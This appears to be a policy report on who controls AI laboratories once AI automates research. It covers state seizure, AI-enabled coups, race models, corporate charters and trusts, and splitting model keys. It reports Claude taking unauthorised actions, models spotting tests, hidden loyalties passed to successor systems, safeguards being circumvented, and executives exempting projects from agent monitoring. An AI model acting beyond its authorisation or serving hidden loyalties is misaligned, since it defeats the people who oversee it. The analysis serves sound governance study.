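In an earlier Anthropic survey, most employees said they could "fully delegate" between none and 20% of their work to AI. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, doubts that such surveys give well-calibrated answers. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* also criticises Anthropic for overlooking that AI could speed up research substantially well before it automates all of it. If METR is right, a company could gain a long lead while still depending on its staff, who would then have some say over how it used that lead.

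### Running a laboratory without its team

The economist Tyler Cowen wrote in June 2026, just after the Commerce Department's directive had led Anthropic to take two models offline, that the government "cannot nationalize these companies and then proceed to run them effectively". He lists this among several constraints on the government in Marginal Revolution's *Sometimes it is hard to solve for the equilibrium* (2026), but doesn't explain it. He discloses in *A Dangerous Turn in AI* that he is a member of Anthropic's Economic Advisory Board.

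The most obvious reason to agree with him is that many researchers would leave or do as little as they could, and officials wouldn't know what to tell the rest to do. Automated research weakens that reason, because a government that seized the example laboratory would have the code, the records and the AGI, and could ask the AGI to work out what the team had been doing and continue the work.

AI systems can already do a simple version of this. CORE-Bench tests whether an AI model can reproduce a published paper's results from the paper's code and data. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, models succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024 and had practically mastered the test 15 months later. A laboratory's code is much larger and messier than a paper's, and reproducing a result is easier than deciding what to try next. Officials would still need people to choose goals and judge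 results, but perhaps a few dozen instead of several hundred. They could look for these people on the team, at rival companies or in the defence industry.

Cowen's other constraints on the government don't depend on the researchers. He thinks the government needs the leading companies to stay in business and wants their stock-market listings to go reasonably well. He thinks it also wants to gain influence by offering other countries access to American models, and to stay ahead of China while open models keep improving. A government with a fully automated laboratory would still have these reasons to leave the companies alone, but they would matter much less if it expected the AGI to decide the outcome of a war.

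Officials still seemed to see some value in the staff after the June directive. When the Commerce Department let selected partners use Mythos 5 again, it also restored access for Anthropic's foreign employees, according to *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*. Cowen had warned that the order would make it much harder for companies to recruit foreigners, who make up a significant share of their best staff. Officials would have had less reason to make this exception if they had believed that AI could do the research.

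A corporate sponsor could do without the team more easily than a state could. Google employs thousands of people who already build and run large models, and it could assign some of them to supervise an AGI within a day. The sponsor in the example is also a large technology company, so it would probably need the original team only for knowledge that nobody had written down and the AGI could not reconstruct.

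### Leaders without their colleagues

People who seize power have always needed many others to obey them. In August 1991, members of the Soviet leadership tried to take over the state, but commanders of an elite unit refused to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup collapsed within three days. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar argue in *AI-enabled coups* (2025) that advanced AI could remove this check, because a leader would no longer need the consent of soldiers, officials and engineers if AI systems could do their work.

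The concern applies to heads of AI companies as well as heads of state. A few people might have exclusive access to the most capable systems and use them to plan strategy, design weapons or break into computer networks, while everyone else had weaker AI or none. They might also replace staff with AI that obeys one person, which would remove the employees who would object to an illegal order, delay it or report it.

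That loyalty could also be hidden. A system might appear to serve its customers, or the army that bought it, while actually serving someone at the company that made it. The danger grows if AI does the research, because a system with a hidden loyalty could pass it on to the systems it helps build, and fewer people would be able to notice.

Leaders could do much of this without releasing a product. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) points out that the most advanced systems will exist first inside the companies that develop them. Companies will want to use them to automate AI research, their scarcest and most valuable labour, and the leading company can use the results to extend its lead. A company may then see less reason to sell its best systems. Stix and colleagues think a growing number will probably never be released outside the company.

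Anthropic's prospectus describes a loop in which each version of Claude helps to build the next. The company believes that the compute it uses internally is "further strengthening our leadership position". A company selling shares has a reason to say so, but the claim also describes how internal use could give its leaders power that customers and competitors can't see.

Automation also makes it easier to keep a project secret from colleagues. Suppose five of the 20 want to pursue a plan that would once have taken 200 people four months. At the leak rate of 0.1% per person per month, there would have been a 55% chance that at least one of the 200 leaked it. If AI agents do the work of the other 195, the chance falls to 2%.

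Colleagues might still notice the agents, but only if somebody is looking at what they do. The Business Times reports in *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* that about 30,000 agents were at work on Anthropic's main internal platform at any one time in August. Software checks every action before an agent carries it out, and that month it blocked over 21,000 of more than a billion decisions, or about one in 47,000. A separate system flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and about 50 of these reach a person. These checks could work well against an agent that misbehaves, but they work against a chief executive only if that person can't exempt a project from them or choose who reads the 50 cases.

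Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar want companies to commit to rules against AI helping with a coup, and to build those rules into their systems. They also propose independent checks for hidden loyalties, tighter security and more outside oversight of the leading projects. They say companies should share powerful capabilities with several independent groups so that no small group has sole access to them, and that governments should apply similar rules to the AI they use, particularly in their armed forces.

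Stix and colleagues recommend written rules on who may use an internal system and for what, with greater access only for those who need it. A technical team would monitor its use, and a separate board would supervise decisions about using it internally. The company would tell selected staff and government agencies what the system could do before using it, and might get energy or better security from the government in return.

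The two sets of proposals conflict over access. Restricting a system to those who need it makes theft and misuse by ordinary employees less likely, but it brings the laboratory closer to the exclusive access that Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar fear. A company could reduce the conflict by limiting the dangerous capabilities to a few people and letting many others read a record of their requests.

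### Who can still stop the people in command

A laboratory that no longer needs its researchers still needs other companies to supply chips, electricity and usually a data centre. Suppliers can also draw a government's attention to a problem. Amazon found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards, and the White House learned of it before the June directive, according to a New York Times column by Ross Douthat quoted in New Savanna (2026). But Amazon could test Fable 5 because Anthropic had released it. A cloud provider can see that a customer's chips are busy without knowing what an unreleased model is doing on them.

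The think tank IFP proposes that the government specify which kinds of automated AI research are likely to pose severe risks and set a threshold for each. A company that crossed one would have incentives to move staff and compute to other work, such as finding new uses for its existing models. To apply these thresholds, regulators too would need someone inside the company to measure the research and report it honestly. Anthropic plans to give outside evaluators access comparable to its own employees', Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*. Such evaluators could report on the research even if the company had very few employees left, provided it could not remove them when they became inconvenient. Regulators might not need a new law to require reports. Stix and colleagues examined more than 20 US and EU legal texts and found that "deploy"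 could usually cover internal use.

Rival companies limit what a small group can do with one system, because they can use their own systems to find the same weaknesses and defend against them. Lawfare notes that Z.ai released its open model GLM-5.2 the day after the June directive. This protection depends on the leading company having only a short lead, and even the example laboratory's four-month lead could amount to years of progress if AI sped up research but not copying.

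Developers could also build AI systems that refuse unlawful orders, which would restore some of the resistance lost when AI replaces staff. Such systems would be an exception to this report's assumption that AI obeys whoever controls it in everything. Their refusal could be more dependable than that of staff, because every copy would refuse at once, without waiting for colleagues or fearing the loss of unvested shares.

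But anyone with the weights and the skill can retrain a system to drop the refusal, and an AGI could supply the skill. Its makers would also have to train it to refuse to help with such retraining, and require several people to approve any change to its training. A government might punish the company for building such limits. The appeals court in Washington relied partly on Claude's refusals when it upheld the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic as a supply-chain risk. And most of what staff might want to resist is lawful. If the sponsor orders the example laboratory to sell its AGI at once, a system that refuses only unlawful orders will help with the sale.

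A reader's comment on *AI-enabled coups* adds that leaders who use AI to seize power have to trust it, since they can't easily use people to control it at the same time. A leader who is unsure whether the system obeys would want to keep some experts who could check it. Those experts could refuse to check it, as long as the leader had no other way to find out whether it obeys.

Staff who can no longer stop the work can still tell a journalist or a regulator about it, but only if they know what is going on. The 20 could cancel the other 980 people's log-ins before starting anything they wanted to hide.

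## Whether promises made before the invention hold afterwards

Staff who expect to lose their influence once AI does the research have a reason to ask for promises while the company still needs their work. Such promises are easiest to get when AGI seems far away. Suppose a company thinks it has a 1% chance of building an AGI and promises to give up $1 trillion of profit if it does. The promise then costs it $10 billion on average. If breaking it would cost $50 billion in damages and lost reputation, the company will keep it. Once the AGI works, keeping the promise costs the full $1 trillion, so the company would save $950 billion by breaking it.

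Even that penalty requires somebody who can impose it. For many promises about AGI, no outsider can sue the company, and the company can rewrite the promise without asking anyone.

### OpenAI's charter

In its April 2018 charter, OpenAI promised to stop competing with any "value-aligned" and "safety-conscious" project that came close to building AGI first, and to start helping it. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of the project succeeding within two years. If two leading developers joined forces like this, neither would have to skip safety work to beat the other.

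OpenAI decides for itself whether a rival meets its charter's conditions for help. Its directors can also rewrite the charter, and a rival that isn't a party to it would struggle to sue over it. The rival would also have to want the help, and competition authorities might object if the two strongest developers stopped competing.

OpenAI has never invoked the clause. Anthropic was an obvious candidate for its help, because Anthropic's founders emphasized safety and its best model roughly matched OpenAI's in the summer of 2026. When OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said that September that AGI had arrived, he implied that it was too late to help anyone else build it first.

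OpenAI made another promise in 2019, when it set up a company to raise money. The first investors could earn at most 100 times what they put in, and anything above that would go to the nonprofit that controlled the company. The cap would matter only if OpenAI became extremely profitable, as it might with an AGI, so investors gave up little by accepting it. OpenAI removed the cap in October 2025, in a restructuring that gave investors ordinary shares and the nonprofit a stake.

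### The Microsoft agreement on AGI

Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019 and received a licence to its technology, but the licence did not cover AGI. OpenAI's nonprofit board would decide when the company had built one. A vote by directors with no shares in the company could therefore have denied Microsoft the most valuable system it had paid for.

The Information reported in December 2024 that OpenAI and Microsoft had agreed to define AGI as systems able to generate about $100 billion in profit. They changed the terms again in October 2025 and in April 2026.

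| | From 2019 | From October 2025 | From April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides that AGI exists | OpenAI's board | OpenAI declares it, and an independent panel of experts must verify it | A declaration no longer affects the rights below |
| Microsoft's licence to models and products | Ends at AGI | Runs to 2032 and covers models made after AGI | Runs to 2032, but others can get licences too |
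| OpenAI's payments to Microsoft from its revenue | No public terms | Continue until the panel verifies AGI | Continue to 2030 whatever OpenAI achieves, up to a cap |

The October 2025 version treated research methods separately. Microsoft's right to OpenAI's confidential methods would end when the panel verified AGI or in 2030, whichever came first. Microsoft also became free to pursue AGI without OpenAI.

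The contract between OpenAI and Microsoft was easier to enforce than a charter because either company could take the other to court. But they could also change it whenever both agreed, and they did so before anyone had declared AGI. OpenAI needed Microsoft's consent to restructure in 2025, so Microsoft could ask for a lot in return. The revised clause lets Microsoft use AGI until 2032, which the original would have prevented.

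### The OpenAI Foundation

In the same restructuring, the nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation and received about 26% of the company, slightly less than Microsoft's 27%. The foundation appoints all the company's directors and can remove them. The attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise charities there, negotiated further conditions. On questions of safety and security, the directors must consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' returns. A foundation committee can stop the release of a model.

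The two attorneys general can enforce these conditions, so the conditions have more force than the charter. Private citizens have had less success. Elon Musk, for example, lost his lawsuit against OpenAI.

The foundation is not very independent of the company it supervises. When the restructuring took effect, all but one of the foundation's directors also sat on the company's board. At OpenAI's March 2026 valuation, a 26% stake would be worth about $220 billion, so a long pause would reduce the foundation's wealth. Staff and investors could also resist the foundation as they resisted the nonprofit's directors in November 2023.

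The release of GPT-6 Astra in 2026 was a less dramatic test. OpenAI paused its biggest training run for a few weeks to tighten security, according to *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* (Rodriguez, 2026). Outside testers then found that Astra could tell about half the time that they were testing it, and told OpenAI that they couldn't determine whether it was safe. OpenAI released it anyway, and the foundation's committee did not stop the release.

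### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

In 2023, Anthropic created a trust whose trustees could elect a gradually increasing number of the company's directors, according to *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023). Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes five trustees with backgrounds in fields such as AI safety and national security, and arrangements meant to insulate them from any financial interest in the company. But a large enough majority of shareholders could change the trust without the trustees' consent.

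Under the November 2026 prospectus, the trust holds a single Class T share that lets it elect and remove a majority of the board. A single Class F share gives the co-founders a majority on general matters, and each founder still at the company has one vote on how to use it, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*.

The trust can't dismiss the chief executive directly, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* points out. It would have to appoint directors willing to do so. That might take weeks, during which the chief executive could appeal to the staff.

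The founders can also change the arrangement if they have enough support. According to thezvi's reading of the October version of the prospectus, founders and employees voting together can overrule the trust. Employees vote on such matters through Class E shares, which they receive almost entirely in proportion to the shares they have pledged to charity. Outside investors such as Amazon and Google can't remove the trust's power by themselves, but the trust has much less protection against the team. If the founders and most employees wanted to release an AGI and the trustees objected, the trustees could lose.

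According to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, once most of Anthropic's founders have left and their share has lapsed, directors will serve three-year terms, with about a third of the seats up for election each year. That would slow a hostile takeover. Even if someone who didn't share Anthropic's mission acquired the Class T share, the directors would have to follow the public benefit provisions.

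Only shareholders can enforce those provisions in court. Delaware law lets them sue a listed public benefit corporation if they hold 2% of its shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less. At the planned listing price, $2 million would buy fewer than 29,000 Anthropic shares, so many funds could bring such a case. But a fund that invested to make money is more likely to complain that Anthropic was too cautious than too reckless.

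The trust has not yet publicly fought the founders over a decision.

### What one careful developer can achieve

Even a team that keeps all its promises couldn't limit the harm from less careful rivals, according to *Can Socially Minded Governance Control the Artificial General Intelligence Beast?*, a paper in *Management Science*. The paper's model assumes that the dangers of AGI are real, that somebody can make a safe AGI product, and that some funders will pay for one even if it doesn't maximise their profits. In the model, for-profit firms can also release AGI products without restrictions.

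In a made-up example, customers would pay up to $100 a month for an unrestricted AGI and up to $70 for a safe one, and each customer costs $20 a month to serve. Once a rival has built the unrestricted system, it can cut its price to $20, which leaves each customer $80 better off. To match that, the developer of the safe system would have to pay people $10 a month to use it. It would lose $30 per customer each month, or $36 billion a year on 100 million customers.

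The careful developer could threaten to do this before the rival invests, hoping to deter it. But the rival can work out that nobody would want to bear such losses once the unrestricted system existed, so it ignores the threat and builds the system.

The assumptions about real dangers, safe products and generous funders all favour the careful developer, so removing them would strengthen the paper's pessimistic conclusion. That conclusion depends on customers preferring the unrestricted product and on the careful developer being able to stop its rival only by competing in the market. If customers in the example valued both products at $100, the careful developer could match the rival's price without a loss. The rival could then never recover its research costs and might not start. A law against unrestricted AGI or an agreement among all the developers would also change the result.

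### Why teams cut corners in a race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models how careful competing teams would be without such an agreement. Each team has a capability $c$ and chooses a safety level $s$ between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest $c - s$ builds AGI first. Its system avoids a disaster with probability $s$. Each team values a disaster at 0, its own safe victory at 1 and a rival's safe victory at $1 - e$, where $e$ is the enmity between teams. When $e = 1$, a team considers a rival's safe victory as bad as a disaster.

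Suppose everyone knows how capable everyone else is, and the leader is ahead of the second team by $\Delta$. If the leader chooses safety $s$, losing is worth $(1-e)s$ to the second team. That team will therefore cut its own safety to $(1-e)s$ in order to win, but no lower. The leader can afford to be more careful than the second team by $\Delta$ at most, so

$$s = \Delta + (1-e)s, \quad \text{which gives} \quad s = \frac{\Delta}{e}$$

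up to a maximum of 1. If full safety would cost the example laboratory six months, its four-month lead is worth $\Delta = 2/3$. With an enmity of 1, it would choose a safety level of 67% and accept a one in three chance of disaster. With an enmity of 0.5 it could be completely safe and still win.

Teams behave differently if they know less. If $n$ teams have capabilities spread evenly between 0 and $\mu$ and no team knows any team's capability, including its own, each chooses $s = \mu/(ne)$, again capped at 1. If each team knows only its own capability, $c$, it chooses $s = c/(1 + (n-1)e)$. The table applies these formulas with $\mu = 1$.

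| Teams | Enmity | Risk of disaster if no team knows any capability | If each team knows only its own | If every team knows all of them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

More teams make a disaster more likely in every column. Knowledge can also increase the danger, because a team takes more risks when it learns that it is weak or only just ahead. But a real team always knows roughly how capable it is, and in these cases, also telling it about its rivals never increases the danger and sometimes reduces it.

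A promise to share gains can reduce enmity, because a team that would own part of its rival's gains, as it could under Bostrom's open global investment model, has less to lose from coming second. A promise can also set the safety level directly, but then each team needs a way to check that the others comply. The race model includes no such checks and treats the race as a single decision, whereas real companies release AI systems every few months and can punish a rival that breaks a promise.

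A more recent model by researchers at KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute accounts for uncertainty about whether the prize exists. In one outcome, the leader pauses and the follower races to overtake it. According to *Who gets to set AI's speed?* in The New Indian Express, that outcome disappears when the follower becomes more afraid of a catastrophe, but not when it has fewer chips. If so, sharing evidence of danger with a rival may do more to support a pause than export controls.

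### Pledges to pause

In September 2023 Anthropic published a Responsible Scaling Policy, which required stronger safeguards for more capable models. The company promised to define its fourth safety level before it reached the third. In May 2025 it released Claude Opus 4 with third-level protections, without having published the detailed warning signs it had promised for the fourth. A spokesperson called the 2023 policy "outdated" and pointed to a later revision, according to Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*.

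The policy also required Anthropic to pause or delay training if a model's abilities outgrew the company's safety controls. Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses* reports that Anthropic removed that requirement in February 2026. No outsider could enforce the policy, and the board could change it after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which had no veto. OpenAI had written a similar exception into its own rules in 2025. Rodriguez notes that OpenAI may relax its safety requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable ones.

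The *Management Science* argument partly excuses the companies. If only careful developers pause, the others may take their customers and their lead, and the world may be no safer. But a company that reasons this way should make its pledge conditional from the start. Anthropic received credit for an unconditional pledge for more than two years, then withdrew it when competition made it harder to keep.

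### The September exchange on pacing

Seven months later, Anthropic's chief executive called on the industry to slow how quickly it makes models more capable, in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, he thought an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk if developers used it to learn how to control their systems. Under his proposal, outside evaluators would first work inside each company, then companies in democratic countries would agree on standards and limits, and finally their governments would seek an agreement with China.

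Anthropic committed itself only to letting outside evaluators watch it. Sam Altman made the same commitment for OpenAI. Every measure that would slow Anthropic depended on somebody else, according to Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026). Competitors would need an exemption from competition law before they could discuss limits. President Trump rejected a slowdown, and the Chinese newspaper Global Times called the proposal an attempt to hold China back, according to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*.

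Soon after outside evaluators were promised, Reuters reported in October that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what the evaluators could publish, because they feared exposing trade secrets. Anthropic announced its terms with the evaluator METR a few days later, on 15 October. Six METR employees have office space, company computers and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors, but they can't see customer data or model architecture. Anthropic can't veto their findings but can require narrowly defined redactions, which METR may question in public, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*.

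thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thinks these arrangements fall short of the access the companies promised. They are still the strongest check on any of the voluntary promises, because people outside the company's chain of command can now see whether it does what it claims. The company chooses its evaluators, however, and the other organisations it works with have less access than METR. SecureBio, which reviews biological and chemical risks, needs Anthropic's approval to publish.

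### The White House accord

On 29 September, Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Each company agreed to monitor its models during training and use, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, and bring in an independent auditor. A board committee at each company would receive the reports and make sure problems were fixed. The signatories wrote that it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" later, according to The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026).

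Trump called the accord "morally binding", but nobody can enforce it in court (Hindustan Times, *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*). It appoints no common auditor and sets no standard method for the tests, so each company can choose an auditor it likes (Business Standard's *US AI accord* sets out the four layers). Basu (2026) summed up its terms in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The Federal Trade Commission can sometimes punish a company for deceiving its customers by breaking a public promise, but promises this vague would be hard to use in such a case.

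The accord also leaves out some of the organisations most likely to capture an AGI. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, attended the meeting but did not sign. The audits would show whether a model behaves as its developer intends, but not who may give it orders, so a sponsor could take over the example laboratory and still comply with every clause.

### Anthropic's delay of 30 November

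Until autumn 2026, the leading companies had slowed down mainly in response to security failures. After Claude took unauthorised actions that summer, Anthropic paused some training and moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026).

On 30 November, 11 days after its shares began trading, Anthropic announced that it had delayed the main training of its next model "by at least six weeks, from November to January". It said no incident had caused the delay. The company wanted the time to protect its weights against theft and make its models behave more reliably. Amodei wrote that "we will extend the delay if we are not satisfied" with progress by then, according to IANS's *Anthropic delays next AI model for safety work*. The company was also moving more than 100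 additional employees, including some senior technical leaders, to safety work, according to Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*.

Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it in research to make later models more capable. Safety and security research is exempt. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls the company's measures "first steps towards voluntarily following this framework" and says Anthropic hopes to formalise them over time. The framework consists of five principles he proposes for a law, one of which would make every leading developer wait 60 to 90 days. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* stresses that he presents the voluntary measures as experiments, not permanent commitments.

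The six-week delay gives up a significant part of Anthropic's lead if its rivals are only a few months behind. For the example laboratory, it would be about a third of the lead. Anthropic accepted the delay without waiting for its rivals, which it was unwilling to do when it withdrew its pledge in February.

Outsiders have little means of checking the delay. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that nobody outside the company saw the original date or will see the day training starts. The October prospectus had already disclosed a delay of "more than a month", so the announcement was less surprising than the headlines suggested. A false statement in a prospectus can lead to lawsuits, so the company is unlikely to have invented the delay. METR's six employees may also be able to see when training begins, but they can't order Anthropic to wait.

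The 14-day rule slows Anthropic only a little at present. If AI made research ten times as fast, Anthropic would lose as much progress in 14 days as it now makes in 140, which is more than a four-month lead. It would therefore be more tempted to shorten the wait, or to classify more work as safety research, as the danger the rule is meant to limit grew. A legal minimum of 60 to 90 days would delay Anthropic even more, but it would also apply to rivals in the same country.

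### A system that no one can run alone

Anyone who makes these promises can break them and argue about the consequences later. A team could instead make it technically impossible for any one party to run its AGI by encrypting the weights and dividing the key among, for example, the 20 people who decide about releases, the sponsor and an outside body.

The mathematician Adi Shamir showed in 1979 how to divide a key so that one part reveals nothing about it. Suppose the key is 7. Draw the line $y = 7 + 3x$ and give the three parties its heights at $x = 1$, $2$ and $3$, which are 10, 13 and 16. Any two of them can draw the line and find the key at $x = 0$. A party that knows only the 10 can draw a line through its point to any value at $x = 0$, so it can't tell what the key is. Real systems use much larger numbers and slightly different arithmetic. If they require three or more parties to recover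 the key, they use a curve instead of a line.

The number of parts required determines who can block whom. Suppose someone trying to seize the system has a 20% chance of winning over or coercing each party, and each party has a 10% chance of being unable or unwilling to help when the system should run. If these chances are independent, the results are as follows.

| Who must agree | Chance that the captor can run the system | Chance that nobody can run it when they should |
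|---|---|---|
| One party holding the whole key | 20% | 10% |
| Any two of three parties | 10% | 3% |
| All three parties | 0.8% | 27% |

In the example laboratory, the sponsor could still take legal title, cancel the log-ins and replace the directors, but it could not decrypt the weights without one of the other two parties. No party could change the arrangement alone. The arrangement would hold from the first day, whereas a promise from the sponsor to wait a year would depend on a court to enforce it.

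Dividing the key protects the weights only until someone runs the model, because the computers must then decrypt the weights, and whoever controls the computers might copy them. Chips that decrypt data only inside a sealed part of the processor would help, but their security would have to withstand the sponsor's own engineers. Martic and colleagues at DeepMind tried a different approach in *Scaling shared model governance via model splitting* (2018), in which each party holds some of the model's layers. They measured how much training a party would need to rebuild the missing layers. The amount depended more on which layers were missing than on how many parameters those layers held, so a careless split could let one party rebuild the rest with little training.

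Britain's experience with nuclear weapons shows the difference between a promised veto and a physical one. Its veto under the Quebec Agreement was only a written promise, and Britain gave it up in January 1948. From 1959 to 1963 the Royal Air Force operated 60 American Thor missiles, which needed two keys to launch. A British officer held one key and an American officer the other, so neither government had to trust the other's promise not to fire alone.

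No leading AI company has announced that an outsider holds such a key to its best model. A company that agreed to this would give up some of its power over its most valuable asset, and investors might object. The arrangement also wouldn't stop people from rebuilding the system with what they know, or a government from ordering everyone within its borders to hand over their parts of the key. Giving one part to somebody abroad would make such an order less effective. But under a directive like the one the Commerce Department issued in June 2026, the team might need an export licence before that person could help run the system.
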